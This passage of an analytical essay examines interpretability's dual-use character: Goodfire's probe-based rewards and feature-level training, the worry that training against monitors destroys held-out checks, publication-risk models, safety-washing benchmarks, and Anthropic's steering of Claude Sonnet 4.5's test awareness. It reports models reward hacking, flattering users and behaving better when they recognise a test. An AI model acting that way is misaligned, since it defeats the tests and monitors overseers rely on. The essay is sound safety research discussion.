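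The essay's example is a text in which a model does basic arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's arithmetic and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire takes the gradient at each token's activations and compares it with the features of a sparse autoencoder:

c_k = (1/T) Σ_t a_k(t) (g_t · f_k)

T is the number of tokens, g_t is the gradient at token t, f_k is the direction of feature k, and a_k(t) measures how active that feature is at token t. A feature gets a large score if it is active in the text and the update would push along its direction. Since the features have labels, the scores give a list of what the text would teach. The list includes arithmetic and pirate speech, as well as encouraging language and a feature for "transitional phrases beginning with So", which nobody meant to teach.

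An engineer could then keep the arithmetic and reject the pirate speech. McGrath also imagines a language model making this choice for every example, guided by a written constitution. Carrying out the choice is harder. Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails, McGrath writes, because the data keep pushing the model to learn it. Goodfire's rule is to avoid fighting gradient descent and look for methods that leave the model an easier way to fit the data. The essay names several published methods as inspiration, including preventative steering (the trick of adding the unwanted concept) and concept ablation.

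Dan Balsam, the company's chief technology officer, offered a more familiar comparison in *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Engineers often freeze some layers of a model and train the rest, and Balsam asked listeners to imagine freezing individual circuits in the same way.

McGrath admits that the pirate example is a toy problem. A developer could solve it by collecting pairs of solutions with and without pirate speech and training the model to prefer the plain ones. The new approach is attractive because it would work on each example inside the training loop and need no extra data. But the essay's chart shows only how the gradient splits, not what happened to a model trained on the arithmetic part alone. McGrath says current techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours.

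McGrath openly expects the plan to make models more capable. They should learn more from fewer examples, because a person's written comment contains far more information than a single score, and McGrath predicts a "dramatically better return to scale". If that forecast is right, intentional design would be a much larger capabilities externality than induction heads were, though "externality" might be the wrong word, since the gain would be part of the purpose.

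### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first full test dealt with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Balsam said in the interview that the company preferred concrete, low-stakes problems that it could measure carefully. With hallucinations, it could check the probe's results against the web.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model, write long answers to questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, picked out the factual claims, searched the web and marked each claim as supported or not. The team then trained two probes on Gemma's activations to imitate Gemini. One finds where a claim starts and ends, and the other estimates whether it is false. Given one false claim and one true one, the second probe rated the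 false one as more likely to be false about 94% of the time.

When that probe flags a claim, Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange. Two other probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, score the result. The reward is the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic. Reinforcement learning uses this reward to update Gemma's weights.

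During training, these reward probes run on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes text generated by the model being trained. Because the copy's weights stay fixed, training can affect the score only by changing that text.

The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting flagged claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting the corrections while Gemma was still writing the answer, which made the rest of it more accurate.

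The 58% figure is for a model with probes running alongside it and 32 attempts at each correction, from which the reward probes help pick the best. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitor and inserted corrections, had roughly 31% fewer hallucinations. A good part of the benefit therefore came from monitoring the model as it wrote, which doesn't require training on its internals.

Gemma's other abilities barely changed. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 72.3 to 73.0, and its score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer and the original made 63.6, so the drop in errors did not come from saying less. Gemini compared 1,000 unlabeled pairs of answers and chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

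The probes also still worked after training. The reward probes selected successful corrections just as well when the team ran them on the trained model instead of the frozen copy. On the trained model, about 85% of the claims that the monitoring probes flagged were false, and the probes caught 56% of all false claims. These results cover one behaviour, 360 training steps and a fairly small model, and the comparison of reward probes used a single training run. Prasad and colleagues wrote that further optimisation might change the outcome. McGrath said in the interview that when the team trained too hard, the model became incoherent before the probe's signal failed.

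Probes were also much cheaper than Gemini with web search. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800 with probes, and the team estimated that it would have cost about $344,000 with Gemini. When the team asked Gemma to rate its own corrections from 1 to 10 and choose the best of 256, the share of successful corrections was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with the probes. Gemma's activations held information about which corrections were good that its ratings did not reflect.

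### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Interpretability tools can also help developers change the data before training starts. In September 2026, Ai2, the research institute behind the open OLMo models, described how Goodfire had done this with Ai2's public training data. Bhalla and colleagues had published the technical paper on this work in June.

The work concerns preference training, in which a model trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to favour the one marked as better. Ai2's preference dataset, Dolci, has about 260,000 such pairs. Training on it raised OLMo's general scores but also made the model more likely to help with harmful requests.

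To find out why, Goodfire ran the pairs through a model before its preference training and used a sparse autoencoder to record which features each answer activated. The researchers grouped features that tend to occur together, and separately grouped pairs whose answers covered similar matter. For each pair i they computed a number u_im, which is positive if feature group m appears more in the preferred answer than in the rejected one. For each data group k they then computed

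Δ_km = (mean of u_im inside group k) − (mean of u_im outside it)

The subtraction matters because preferred answers are often longer and activate more features of every kind. A large positive Δ predicts that training will strengthen those features in that sort of conversation.

These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how much feature groups changed after training, and 58% for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt. Using the method, the team found pairs in which the preferred answer went along with a harmful request presented as fiction and the rejected answer refused. They also found behaviours nobody would have written a test for. For example, preference training made the model more likely to write fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

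Bhalla and colleagues compared several remedies for the weakened safeguards on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adjusting the reward with a feature or probe score worked most consistently, restoring refusals of harmful requests while keeping much of the gain in general ability. In related work on an earlier OLMo model, Goodfire used a probe to find the training examples responsible for a harmful behaviour. Removing those examples reduced the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their preferred and rejected labels reduced it by 78%, which suggests that many of the labels were wrong.

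Other problems were much easier to predict than to fix. After preference training, models often invented web links when users asked for help with sensitive subjects, and they flattered users who asked nonsensical physics questions. According to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, the available fixes only partly reduced the invented links and could not fully remove the flattery.

The project also depended on Ai2 publishing its individual examples and intermediate models. A company with private data could use the method on its own models, but outsiders couldn't check the result.

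Using interpretability tools to repair training data is probably less likely to make them unreliable than using them as a reward, because developers choose what to remove once, before training, and can read the examples. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) proposes a similar use for probes that detect reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers intended. Engineers could pause a run when the probes flag reward hacking, then repair the faulty task that rewarded it. The probes would still influence the next model, though indirectly.

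### The loss of a held-out check

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed using interpretability as a held-out check, which is a test that developers keep out of training so that the model is not optimised to pass it. For example, a low reading from a deception probe is some evidence that a model is honest if training used only the model's answers. If training also penalised the model whenever the probe fired, developers should expect a low reading whether or not the model became honest.

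Some safety researchers call training on such signals "the most forbidden technique". Critics objected to Goodfire partly because they thought it would sell this kind of training to the companies building the strongest models, which would then have better products but could no longer rely on the signals to test them. Goodfire has commercial reasons to pursue this training. It lists the intentional design of models as one of the two main uses of its platform, and OpenAI later considered buying the firm, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

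In an essay, McGrath calls the conflict "a real tension" and suggests using one set of tools for training and another for testing. This would fit the compute limits of each stage, since a training tool has to run quickly on every example, while a test happens once before release and can be slow and thorough. Developers could use sparse autoencoders in training, for example, and reserve other tools for testing, such as activation oracles (language models that answer questions about another model's activations) and agents that investigate a model over a long period.

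How well this works depends on whether the two sets of tools fail independently. McGrath concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how different they can be. If training makes that assumption false, both sets could fail together. McGrath has more hope for flexible tools such as activation oracles, but calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them near a frontier model.

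In the interview, McGrath said that nobody should yet use intentional design to train a frontier model, citing the principle "first, do no harm". Researchers would first have to show that auditors could find hidden problems at least as well in models trained with the method as in models trained without it. Balsam advised against using it now to make a model less deceptive, and said that some properties might always need to stay off limits. Their position is closer to the critics' than the essay's title suggests. But it binds only Goodfire, and the hallucination paper gives other companies most of what they would need to try the method.

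### Nanda's defence

Neel Nanda, whose list of reasons for doing interpretability had prompted Segerie's essay, defended the research in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). It seemed odd to him to single out Goodfire, because he and several safety groups had also worked on the subject. He was unsure whether frontier developers should ever use such methods, and thought that uncertainty was the reason to study them.

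Nanda argued that all training optimizes an imperfect proxy for what developers want. Developers already train on a model's answers, and whether training on its internals is worse is an empirical question. Internals might also help developers specify things that answers don't reveal, such as whether a model behaved well only because it could tell someone was watching.

Nanda considers some variants much riskier than others. Methods look most promising where the model has another good way to do the task. If a model could fit the fine-tuning examples equally easily by learning a narrow lesson or a broad harmful one, a light intervention may be enough to make it learn the narrow one. If the model can only do well by defeating the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. Nanda worries less about using the probe's score as a reward, with no gradient passing through the probe, than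 about adding the score to the loss. Nanda worries more about regularly retraining the probe. This would probably make the method more effective, but it might produce models that no new probe can read. If the probe is frozen, researchers can probably train another one afterwards.

The effect on auditing also depends on the purpose of the training. Nanda guesses that using internals to improve a product, such as by making code tidier or better fitting the user's language and culture, would harm auditing less than using them to make a model safe. A probe for code style has little to do with a probe for deception. Training against reward hacking is much closer to deception detection, and could damage the signals that auditors need most. Someone concerned mainly about faster capabilities progress would consider the product improvements worse.

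Nanda also doubted that the held-out check was as useful as critics assumed, because Nanda did not trust any existing lie detector. One commenter replied that internals matter because they are the last thing auditors can fall back on. If developers train on a model's answers, auditors can still read its written reasoning, and if that becomes unreliable, they can examine its activations. Once developers train on activations too, auditors have no further fallback. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that one can become unreliable without the others doing so.

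The same commenter thought AI companies would adopt any useful method unless somebody had already shown that it did harm. Nanda replied that outsiders could easily run the tests and offered to find a student to do it. By November, Nanda was a co-author on Wong and colleagues' experiments. But such experiments only help if companies wait for the results, which the commenter thought they wouldn't do.

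People also disagreed about how soon companies could use model internals in training. Nanda had called it a "massive pain" to do this in a frontier company's highly optimised training software, and expected no adoption in the near future without a large gain. A commenter asked why developers could not simply make a probe's output part of the reward in the last stages of training, and Nanda agreed that this would be only fairly annoying. But one person said the changes were simple and would take a few days at most, and another pointed out that companies already combine many kinds of reward at that stage. Nanda later noted that reward models, the networks that companies have used to score answers, are much like probes on a model's last layer, which suggested that the software could handle probes.

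The commenters seem to have the stronger argument about rewards. Prasad and colleagues used a standard reinforcement learning setup apart from the reward itself. Running their frozen copy as a second model during training is a significant expense at frontier scale, though cheaper than having a strong model check every claim on the web. Passing gradients through a probe, or retraining it during a run, would require much larger changes to the software. The easiest variant to adopt is therefore also one that Nanda finds less worrying. This is mildly reassuring about auditing, but it also means that technical difficulty will not delay companies for long if the method improves their products.

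### Why hallucination work counts as both

Reducing hallucinations is safety work because a model that invents a drug dose can hurt someone. Customers also want fewer hallucinations from a paid assistant, and a model can do more useful work if its long answers are accurate. The same change in the weights makes the model both safer and more useful, whatever the engineers intended.

Goodfire's result looks good for safety by the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed in 2022, because false claims fell while general benchmark scores stayed about the same. But this conclusion depends on counting factual accuracy as a safety metric. If it counts as a capability instead, the experiment was capabilities research that succeeded at a narrow task.

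The method is more clearly dual-use than the result. Prasad and colleagues present it as a cheap source of rewards for any open-ended task whose quality the model already represents internally, and they suggest sycophancy and needlessly long code as the next targets. With a different probe, much the same pipeline could improve something unrelated to safety. Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model* already advertises a related use, in which a model given feedback from its own internals proposed about 30% more viable candidate materials.

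## Can safety insights be separated from capability insights?

Goodfire's reward method could make a model more honest or just better at its job, depending on what the probe detects. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan had suggested three years earlier, in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023), that useful interpretability results could often improve either safety or capabilities. They asked several people in AI safety whether researchers should keep some findings private.

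### Why a clean record may prove little

Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways interpretability research might advance capabilities. An attempt to make a network easier to interpret might also make it more capable, although they knew of no example. A finding might inspire a new design, as research on induction heads did for H3. Interpretability tools might speed up ordinary engineering. For instance, if developers could see whether a model had learned a concept, they could adjust the fine-tuning and try again sooner.

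In 2023 there was little sign that interpretability research had sped up capabilities. Most capability advances had come from broad ideas and trial and error, and very few from a detailed understanding of a network. Woodside and Hendrycks had counted this record in the field's favour, but Hobbhahn and Chan thought a tool's potential for capabilities was probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because both depend on how much insight the tool gives. If so, the record might only mean that interpretability was too far behind the best models to be useful for anything.

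Lucius Bushnaq, one of the people they asked, went further and guessed that alignment would require people to understand language models well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without training it, and have it perform about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who understood models that well could probably improve them enormously. Engineers had found current designs mostly by "not-very-educated guesswork", so Bushnaq saw little reason to think those designs were close to the limits of the hardware and data.

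A commenter on the post compared this to quantum mechanics, which does not divide into one branch for reactors and another for bombs. The commenter also doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help safety somewhat more than capabilities. Researchers might find out only years after publication.

This view depends on how much understanding safety requires. A probe can separate true sentences from false ones even though nobody knows how the model represents truth. If tools like that are good enough to catch a deceptive model, safety could benefit long before anyone can write GPT-2 by hand. Bushnaq thought detecting deception would take far more understanding than the field had.

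### Replies from other researchers

The most direct defence of interpretability's record appeared in the comments on Nate Soares's *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities* (2023). One commenter had argued that successful interpretability tools would be debugging tools, like those that engineers in fields such as computer graphics already use to see what each stage of a program is doing. Another asked for a single substantial advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and wrote that the field had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities". Someone then offered Hyena as an example. Induction heads deserve little of the credit for Hyena and its successors, so "pretty much zero" fairly described mechanistic interpretability in 2023. The description is less accurate if interpretability includes the engineers' studies of attention that Potts counts.

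The same defender pointed out that two things that are hard to separate in an argument can still be easy to separate by measurement. Researchers can test safety and general ability before and after applying a method, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended. But this works best for methods meant to improve a model. The induction-head papers mainly offered an explanation, and any gain in capabilities came later, when the designers of H3 used that explanation in a different architecture, so tests on the models in the original papers could not have measured it.

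Stephen Casper, whom Hobbhahn and Chan also asked, observed that more interpretable models are usually less capable, though he named model editing and some architectures as exceptions. Compressing a network, dividing it into modules or forcing its information through a bottleneck tends to make it easier to interpret but worse at its task. Casper thought it might be especially important to publish such methods. They do seem unlikely to speed up AI, but companies have little incentive to adopt methods that make their models less capable. His argument also doesn't cover research that explains a model without altering it.

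Casper also questioned why interpretability was singled out, arguing that many kinds of basic research can help capabilities and that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers had helped to develop, was already "changing the world". A contributor who signed only as Richard considered it clearly good to publish almost all mechanistic interpretability research. Richard ranked the risk so far below other problems that objections to publishing seemed to come from a moral rule against contributing to capabilities rather than from an estimate of the harm.

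Neel Nanda agreed with much of the proportionality argument. He thought interpretability had done little for either capabilities or alignment because researchers weren't yet good at it, and he expected real success to help both. But he also expected interpretability to be far better on balance than most capabilities work. He thought the field would need many more people to succeed, including academics who are excited about making models more capable, and that secrecy would keep them out. He therefore called "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard. He cared more about which projects researchers choose, since a project whose results would be harmful to publish is usually not worth doing.

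Nanda did worry about results that directly help capabilities, and gave induction heads as an example. He wanted researchers to ask whether a finding would help someone improve a model without adding to anyone's understanding of it. He thought indirect effects, such as a basic insight that someone else later builds on, were too hard to predict to be worth worrying about. The line between direct and indirect effects is blurry, because H3's designers also built on someone else's basic insight.

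### A toy model of publication

A simple calculation shows what the proportionality argument does and does not imply. The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose dangerous AI will arrive in month T and adequate safety methods will be ready in month R. The safety margin is T − R. Publishing a result saves c months of capability work and s months of safety work, so the new margin is

(T − c) − (R − s) = (T − R) + s − c

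Publication improves the margin if the safety benefit, s, is larger than the capability benefit, c. If the two benefits are proportional, so that c = ks, the margin changes by (1 − k)s.

One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post imagined that good public tools might let everyone look inside their models while bringing capabilities forward by six months over the following five years. If those tools also saved nine months of safety work, the result would be a net gain of three months for safety, but if they saved only four, it would be a net loss of two.

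Suppose the research is twice as good. The first case becomes s = 18 and c = 12, a gain of six months, and the second becomes s = 8 and c = 12, a loss of four. Better research makes the gain or loss larger, but which of the two it is depends only on whether k is below 1. The proportionality argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a clean record, but not by itself a reason for secrecy. Someone who wants secrecy also has to argue that k is large, and weak tools give almost no evidence about k because both of their effects are close to zero.

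The value of c also has to exclude progress that would have happened anyway. If another company would have found the same trick four months later, publication can bring it forward by four months at most. Far more people work on capabilities than on interpretability, so somebody else will probably find a useful trick soon, whereas a missing safety result may go undiscovered for years. This lowers k, and it is also why some people object to judging research only by whether it advances safety more than capabilities.

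*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a post by members of the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that small accelerations matter more than they seem to because progress compounds. A commenter replied that in an exponential model there is nothing extra to count. Let capability be

C(t) = C₀ e^(rt)

where r is the growth rate, and suppose that a result multiplies C by m. Capability then reaches every later level ln(m)/r months earlier, whether that level was one year away or ten. If C doubles every 12 months, for example, a 6% improvement saves about one month. The gap in capability keeps growing, but the gap in time does not. The same is true whenever the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached.

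Progress also depends on work that a clever result does not speed up, such as building chip factories and training engineers. Another participant in the discussion thought making AI look a year more advanced today might bring dangerous AI only about half a year closer.

### How much a month is worth

The toy model treats a month of capability progress and a month of safety research as equally important. They may not be, because an earlier arrival also leaves less time for laws, institutions and everything else that might reduce the danger. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, one reader offered an estimate that allows for this:

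cost as a share of benefit = A × B × C

A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of AI researchers, which the commenter put between 1% and 10%. B is the capability progress that safety researchers cause by accident divided by what they would cause if they worked on capabilities directly, which the commenter guessed was 10%. C is the harm of one month of faster capabilities divided by the benefit of one month of faster safety research, which the commenter guessed was 10. The product is between 1% and 10%, so the side effects would cancel at most a tenth of the benefit.

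A × B is the toy model's k, and publication is good on balance if k is below 1/C. If C is 10, the limit is 10%, and the tools that save nine months of safety work and six months of capability work would do far more harm than good. But the commenter's guesses for A and B put k between 0.1% and 1%, far below that limit.

The commenter then lowered the estimate to about 1%, because capabilities research is only part of what shortens timelines. On these numbers, avoiding 30% of safety topics to prevent side effects would lose much more than it gained. The main disagreement was over B. The commenter had the impression that many safety researchers would put B near 100%, and near ten times that for good alignment work. At the higher figure, the harm would be between one and ten times the benefit.

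Nobody has measured B for interpretability. It is probably higher than for safety research in general, since more of the work concerns how networks compute. But an average of 1,000% seems implausible, because interpretability researchers would have to advance capabilities ten times as fast as people who are trying to do so, and the record on H3 and its successors is nowhere near that.

### Why averages can mislead

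An average can hide a rare result that matters more than all the others. Suppose 99 results each improve the safety margin by 0.02 months, about 15 hours, and one result reduces it by three months. The total is

99 × 0.02 − 3 = −1.02 months

Of the 100 decisions to publish, 99 were right, but the field has still done harm. Someone who checked 50 of the results at random would have an even chance of missing the harmful one and reporting that none were harmful.

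With these numbers, it takes 150 good results to make up for one bad one. To be 95% confident that bad results are rarer than that, an observer would need to see about 450 harmless results in a row. This also assumes that later results resemble earlier ones, which the proportionality argument gives reason to doubt. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise warned that five minor publications with no ill effects are little evidence of what a major one would do.

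Hobbhahn and Chan also acknowledged that the benefits are just as uneven. In their numerical example, one extra result worth +3 months would bring the total to +1.98. The largest benefit and the largest harm may come from the same discovery. They gave the example of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A breakthrough there could greatly improve people's understanding of language models, but might also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten. They thought a method for listing the stored features would be less risky than a basic insight into how transformers use them. Many researchers later adopted sparse autoencoders, which are the less risky kind of advance.

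### What the safety-washing test measures

The test that Ren and colleagues developed for safety benchmarks replaces such guesses with measurements. They put the scores of all their models into a table with one row per model and one column per ability test. Each column is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test dominates because of its units. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. In symbols,

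capability score of model i = (B · PC₁)_i

where B is the table and PC₁ is the list of weights. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, for example, and a small Qwen model −7.56.

The team then compared each model's rank on the capability score with its rank on a safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. The team counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. The table gives some results for chat models, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

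| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of social groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
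| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks in the study mostly measured capability. It is hard to guess which ones from their subject matter. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality, but ETHICS tests what a model knows, while MACHIAVELLI measures how it behaves.

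Sometimes it is possible to separate the two parts of a measure exactly. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. It is the sum of two terms:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the confidence the model reports and p is how often it is right at that confidence. The first term is the calibration error, and the second depends only on the model's accuracy. A model that reports 60% and is right 60% of the time has a Brier score of 0 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. One that reports 95% and is right 95% of the time scores 0.0475. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second appears five times better because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure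 based on the first term alone had a 20.1% correlation.

Readers raised two good objections to the method. The commenter nostalgebraist raised one under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary of the paper. The paper treats a benchmark as open to safety-washing if it has both a high correlation with capability and a steep slope, but it never explains how the two relate. If every increase in capability raised a safety score slightly, from 90.0 to 90.1 and then 90.2, the correlation would be perfect, but training a larger model would barely improve the score. One of the team agreed that the variation in safety scores was a more natural way to express this.

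Another reader noted that the correlations reflect the history of AI as well as the benchmarks, because newer models tend to be more capable and have also had more safety training. Capability and safety could therefore rise together without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues also tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chatbots. TruthfulQA still had a correlation of 69.7% among these models, which partly addresses the objection. However, all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the team recommended repeating the measurements as training methods change.

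The study left out interpretability because the field had no established benchmark. Someone could build one by planting a flaw in each of 26 models and scoring how often auditors with a given tool find it. If the scores correlated strongly with the models' general capabilities, flaws would be easier to find in more capable models, and a company could present a larger model as progress in interpretability. A low correlation would mean that progress depends on better tools.

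Neither result would show whether publishing the tool helps people build stronger models, because the method compares finished models, while a capabilities externality depends on what engineers do after reading a paper. The method can show that a claim of safety progress is misleading, but it cannot estimate k.

The team's explanation for safety-washing is more relevant to interpretability. They wrote that people often label work as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it, even when it is close to ordinary capabilities research. Interpretability work could be mislabeled this way, since the same analysis of an attention layer could come from a safety team or from engineers trying to reduce memory use.

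### Publishing, sharing privately and withholding

Hobbhahn and Chan began with the reasons for publishing openly, which is the usual practice. Alignment is probably too hard for a small group to solve, newcomers can't build on documents they never see, and authors check their work more carefully when strangers will read it. One commenter added that tools improve mainly through use. Thousands of people have corrected and extended PyTorch, the standard software for building neural networks, and a private interpretability library wouldn't get that help.

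Hobbhahn and Chan proposed deciding case by case how widely to share research, with safer work shared more widely. A researcher could show a draft to a few trusted people, post it on a forum such as LessWrong, release a public preprint or submit it to a major conference. They thought basic insights about how networks work carried the most risk, detection methods such as probes carried less, and another example of a known kind of circuit carried very little. Publication is hard to reverse, so they advised caution by default. But they told beginners not to worry, since a first project without a mentor is very unlikely to do much harm.

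This seems sensible if a few results account for most of the harm. In the example with 100 results, reviewers who caught the one bad result could wrongly hold back dozens of ordinary ones and still do more good than harm. But the bad result is hard to recognise. Hobbhahn and Chan rated probes as fairly safe, and three years later Goodfire was using them to compute rewards. Authors also can't fully control how widely a paper spreads. Nanda's study of modular arithmetic spread widely among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

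Others wanted much more secrecy. In *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, Magdalena Wache concluded that capabilities externalities were a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. Soares told Hobbhahn and Chan that, with "magic coordination powers", he would create a large interpretability community that shared everything internally and nothing with outsiders. Its members would promise not to use their findings to advance capabilities until people understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. Soares did not think the field was close to dangerous insights yet, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth, but he expected the field to need privacy before it succeeded. Bushnaq wanted researchers to set up confidentiality agreements early, even ones based only on honour, because there might be no time later.

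It is unclear who could belong to such a network. Commenters noted in 2023 that Anthropic published the most interpretability research and also built frontier models. If the network admitted Anthropic's researchers, it would share its best ideas with people who work beside capabilities teams, but without them it would lack some of the field's most productive researchers. The commenters disagreed about how much pressure Anthropic's interpretability team was under to help the rest of the company. One supporter of secrecy suggested a website where authors choose who may read each paper, perhaps with a legal promise not to use it for capabilities, but could not picture it working.

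Casper suggested that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, and that anyone who does it should have no financial stake in the products that might result. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* offers a more detailed way to choose among projects. It argues that most interpretability research probably doesn't help with small adjustments to existing models, because engineers can test those quickly without it. The greater danger is a finding that opens up a new kind of design and draws the rest of the field to interpretability "like a pack of ravenous hyenas". Even then, it argues, the net effect could be smaller than it looks, because the engineers drawn in would otherwise have been improving models in other ways.

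Shovelain and McKernon recommend studying what an AI system values rather than how it plans, because developers can use knowledge of how it plans to make it a better planner. They also consider explanations for people much safer than explanations for AI systems, which could use them to improve themselves. The distinction between values and planning is attractive, and the same reasoning favours work on detecting deception. But a method for finding a model's goals might work equally well for finding its plans. If so, even if the first paper safely studied only goals, later papers could use its method to study plans.

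Shovelain and McKernon also considered what would happen if cautious people left interpretability. Companies have commercial reasons to continue the work, and might do it with less care and more publicity. But they suspected that commercially minded researchers already far outnumbered the cautious ones, so interpretability would lose little and other safety work could gain a lot.

Some more recent proposals instead favour much greater openness. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a world in which everyone can see the same training code and designs as any AI researcher and run the same experiments. This would make it much easier to work out what the rules for AI should be and to enforce them. *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes making almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs visible under an agreement between the United States and China, because each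 side has to verify that the other is complying. Hiding an interpretability paper would achieve little under such an agreement, but without one, the same openness would let every developer copy the others' best methods.

Actual practice is harder to describe, because groups that withhold results rarely say so. Conjecture said in 2023 that it had a policy on hazardous information because it was concerned about the side effects of safety work. In 2026 researchers were still publishing some plainly dual-use results. Goodfire released the details of its reward method, and Nanda and his co-authors published their experiments on training against monitors. The largest AI companies can use any public interpretability finding in their unpublished designs without outsiders learning whether it helped.

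## How interpretability results enter decisions to deploy AI systems

AI companies publish some of their interpretability findings, partly in system cards, the reports on tests and safeguards that accompany new models. Critics fear that these findings make people more confident in a model than they should be. In 2023 one critic, summarising a talk given at MIT, called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early science, and thought it was helping companies like Anthropic with safety-washing more than it was reducing existential risk.

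The talk gave two reasons for pessimism. The first was that an advanced AI agent would do much of its thinking outside the network. It might, for example, write half a plan into a file and return to it the next day. An auditor who understood the network perfectly would still have to understand the file and everything else the agent uses. The second was that companies have little incentive to give up a capability gain or submit to monitoring, so they would probably use whatever they learned to build stronger models.

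Segerie's complaint about a "false sense of control" is different because it applies even if no one misleads anyone. Engineers who can label a model's features and steer it may sincerely come to believe they control it.

An interpretability result can become falsely reassuring as it passes from researchers to regulators. Suppose a probe catches 90% of the lies in a set that researchers scripted. The developer writes in the system card that the probe found no sign of deception in its new model, and a regulator concludes that the model is honest. But the probe might catch far fewer of the lies a model tells without a script, and the regulator never hears about that limitation. To show that this happens in practice, a critic has to find a real case where someone believed or decided something that the findings didn't support.

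### Test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. During safety tests, the model sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. This is a problem because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently with real users.

Anthropic's researchers tried to find out how much this mattered by changing the model's activations. The basic method is to collect pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks real, and to compare the average activations:

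v = mean(a | test-like prompt) − mean(a | realistic prompt)

If a direction in a model's activations roughly represents "this is a test", researchers can subtract it and rerun the safety scenarios. When Anthropic suppressed such directions in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more in some scenarios, although serious misbehaviour stayed uncommon.

Results like this are hard to interpret. Subtracting any large vector can damage a model and make it act strangely, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of subtracting random vectors of the same size. Small counts can also mislead. If a model misbehaves in 0 of 100 runs before the change and 3 of 100 after it, chance alone would put all three cases in the second group about one time in eight. The suppression may be incomplete, too. A model might stop mentioning the test but still recognise it, in which case the experiment understates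 how much its good behaviour depends on test awareness.

Still, Anthropic's publication of the experiment was close to the opposite of safety-washing, because it gave readers a reason to trust the company's other test results a little less. The experiment also revealed something that would have been hard to find with ordinary testing, since no prompt can reliably stop a model from treating a scenario as a possible test.

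The case that the result affected the release is weaker. Anthropic had not said publicly how large an increase in misbehaviour in this experiment would lead it to delay the model. The result helped readers understand the decision to release, but there is no sign that it could have reversed that decision.

Neel Nanda took a similar view of the whole practice in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, published early in 2026. He wrote that Anthropic had only very recently begun to mention interpretability in system cards, and he called its uses there "experimental and non-load-bearing", meaning that the case for releasing the model would have been about as strong without them. He hoped this would change, but did not want people to take it for granted.

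If Nanda was right, the companies' own staff were not relying on interpretability at that time, so it probably gave them little false reassurance. But outside readers see a section about the model's internals next to sections about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and may not realise that it counted for much less in the decision to deploy.

Nanda did name one use of internals that had proved important, the misuse probe, which detects harmful requests such as those for help with a weapon. Developers can test a misuse probe on thousands of harmful and harmless requests and count its mistakes before they rely on it. They can't do the same for a deception probe, because nobody has a large collection of real cases in which a frontier model tried to deceive its developers.

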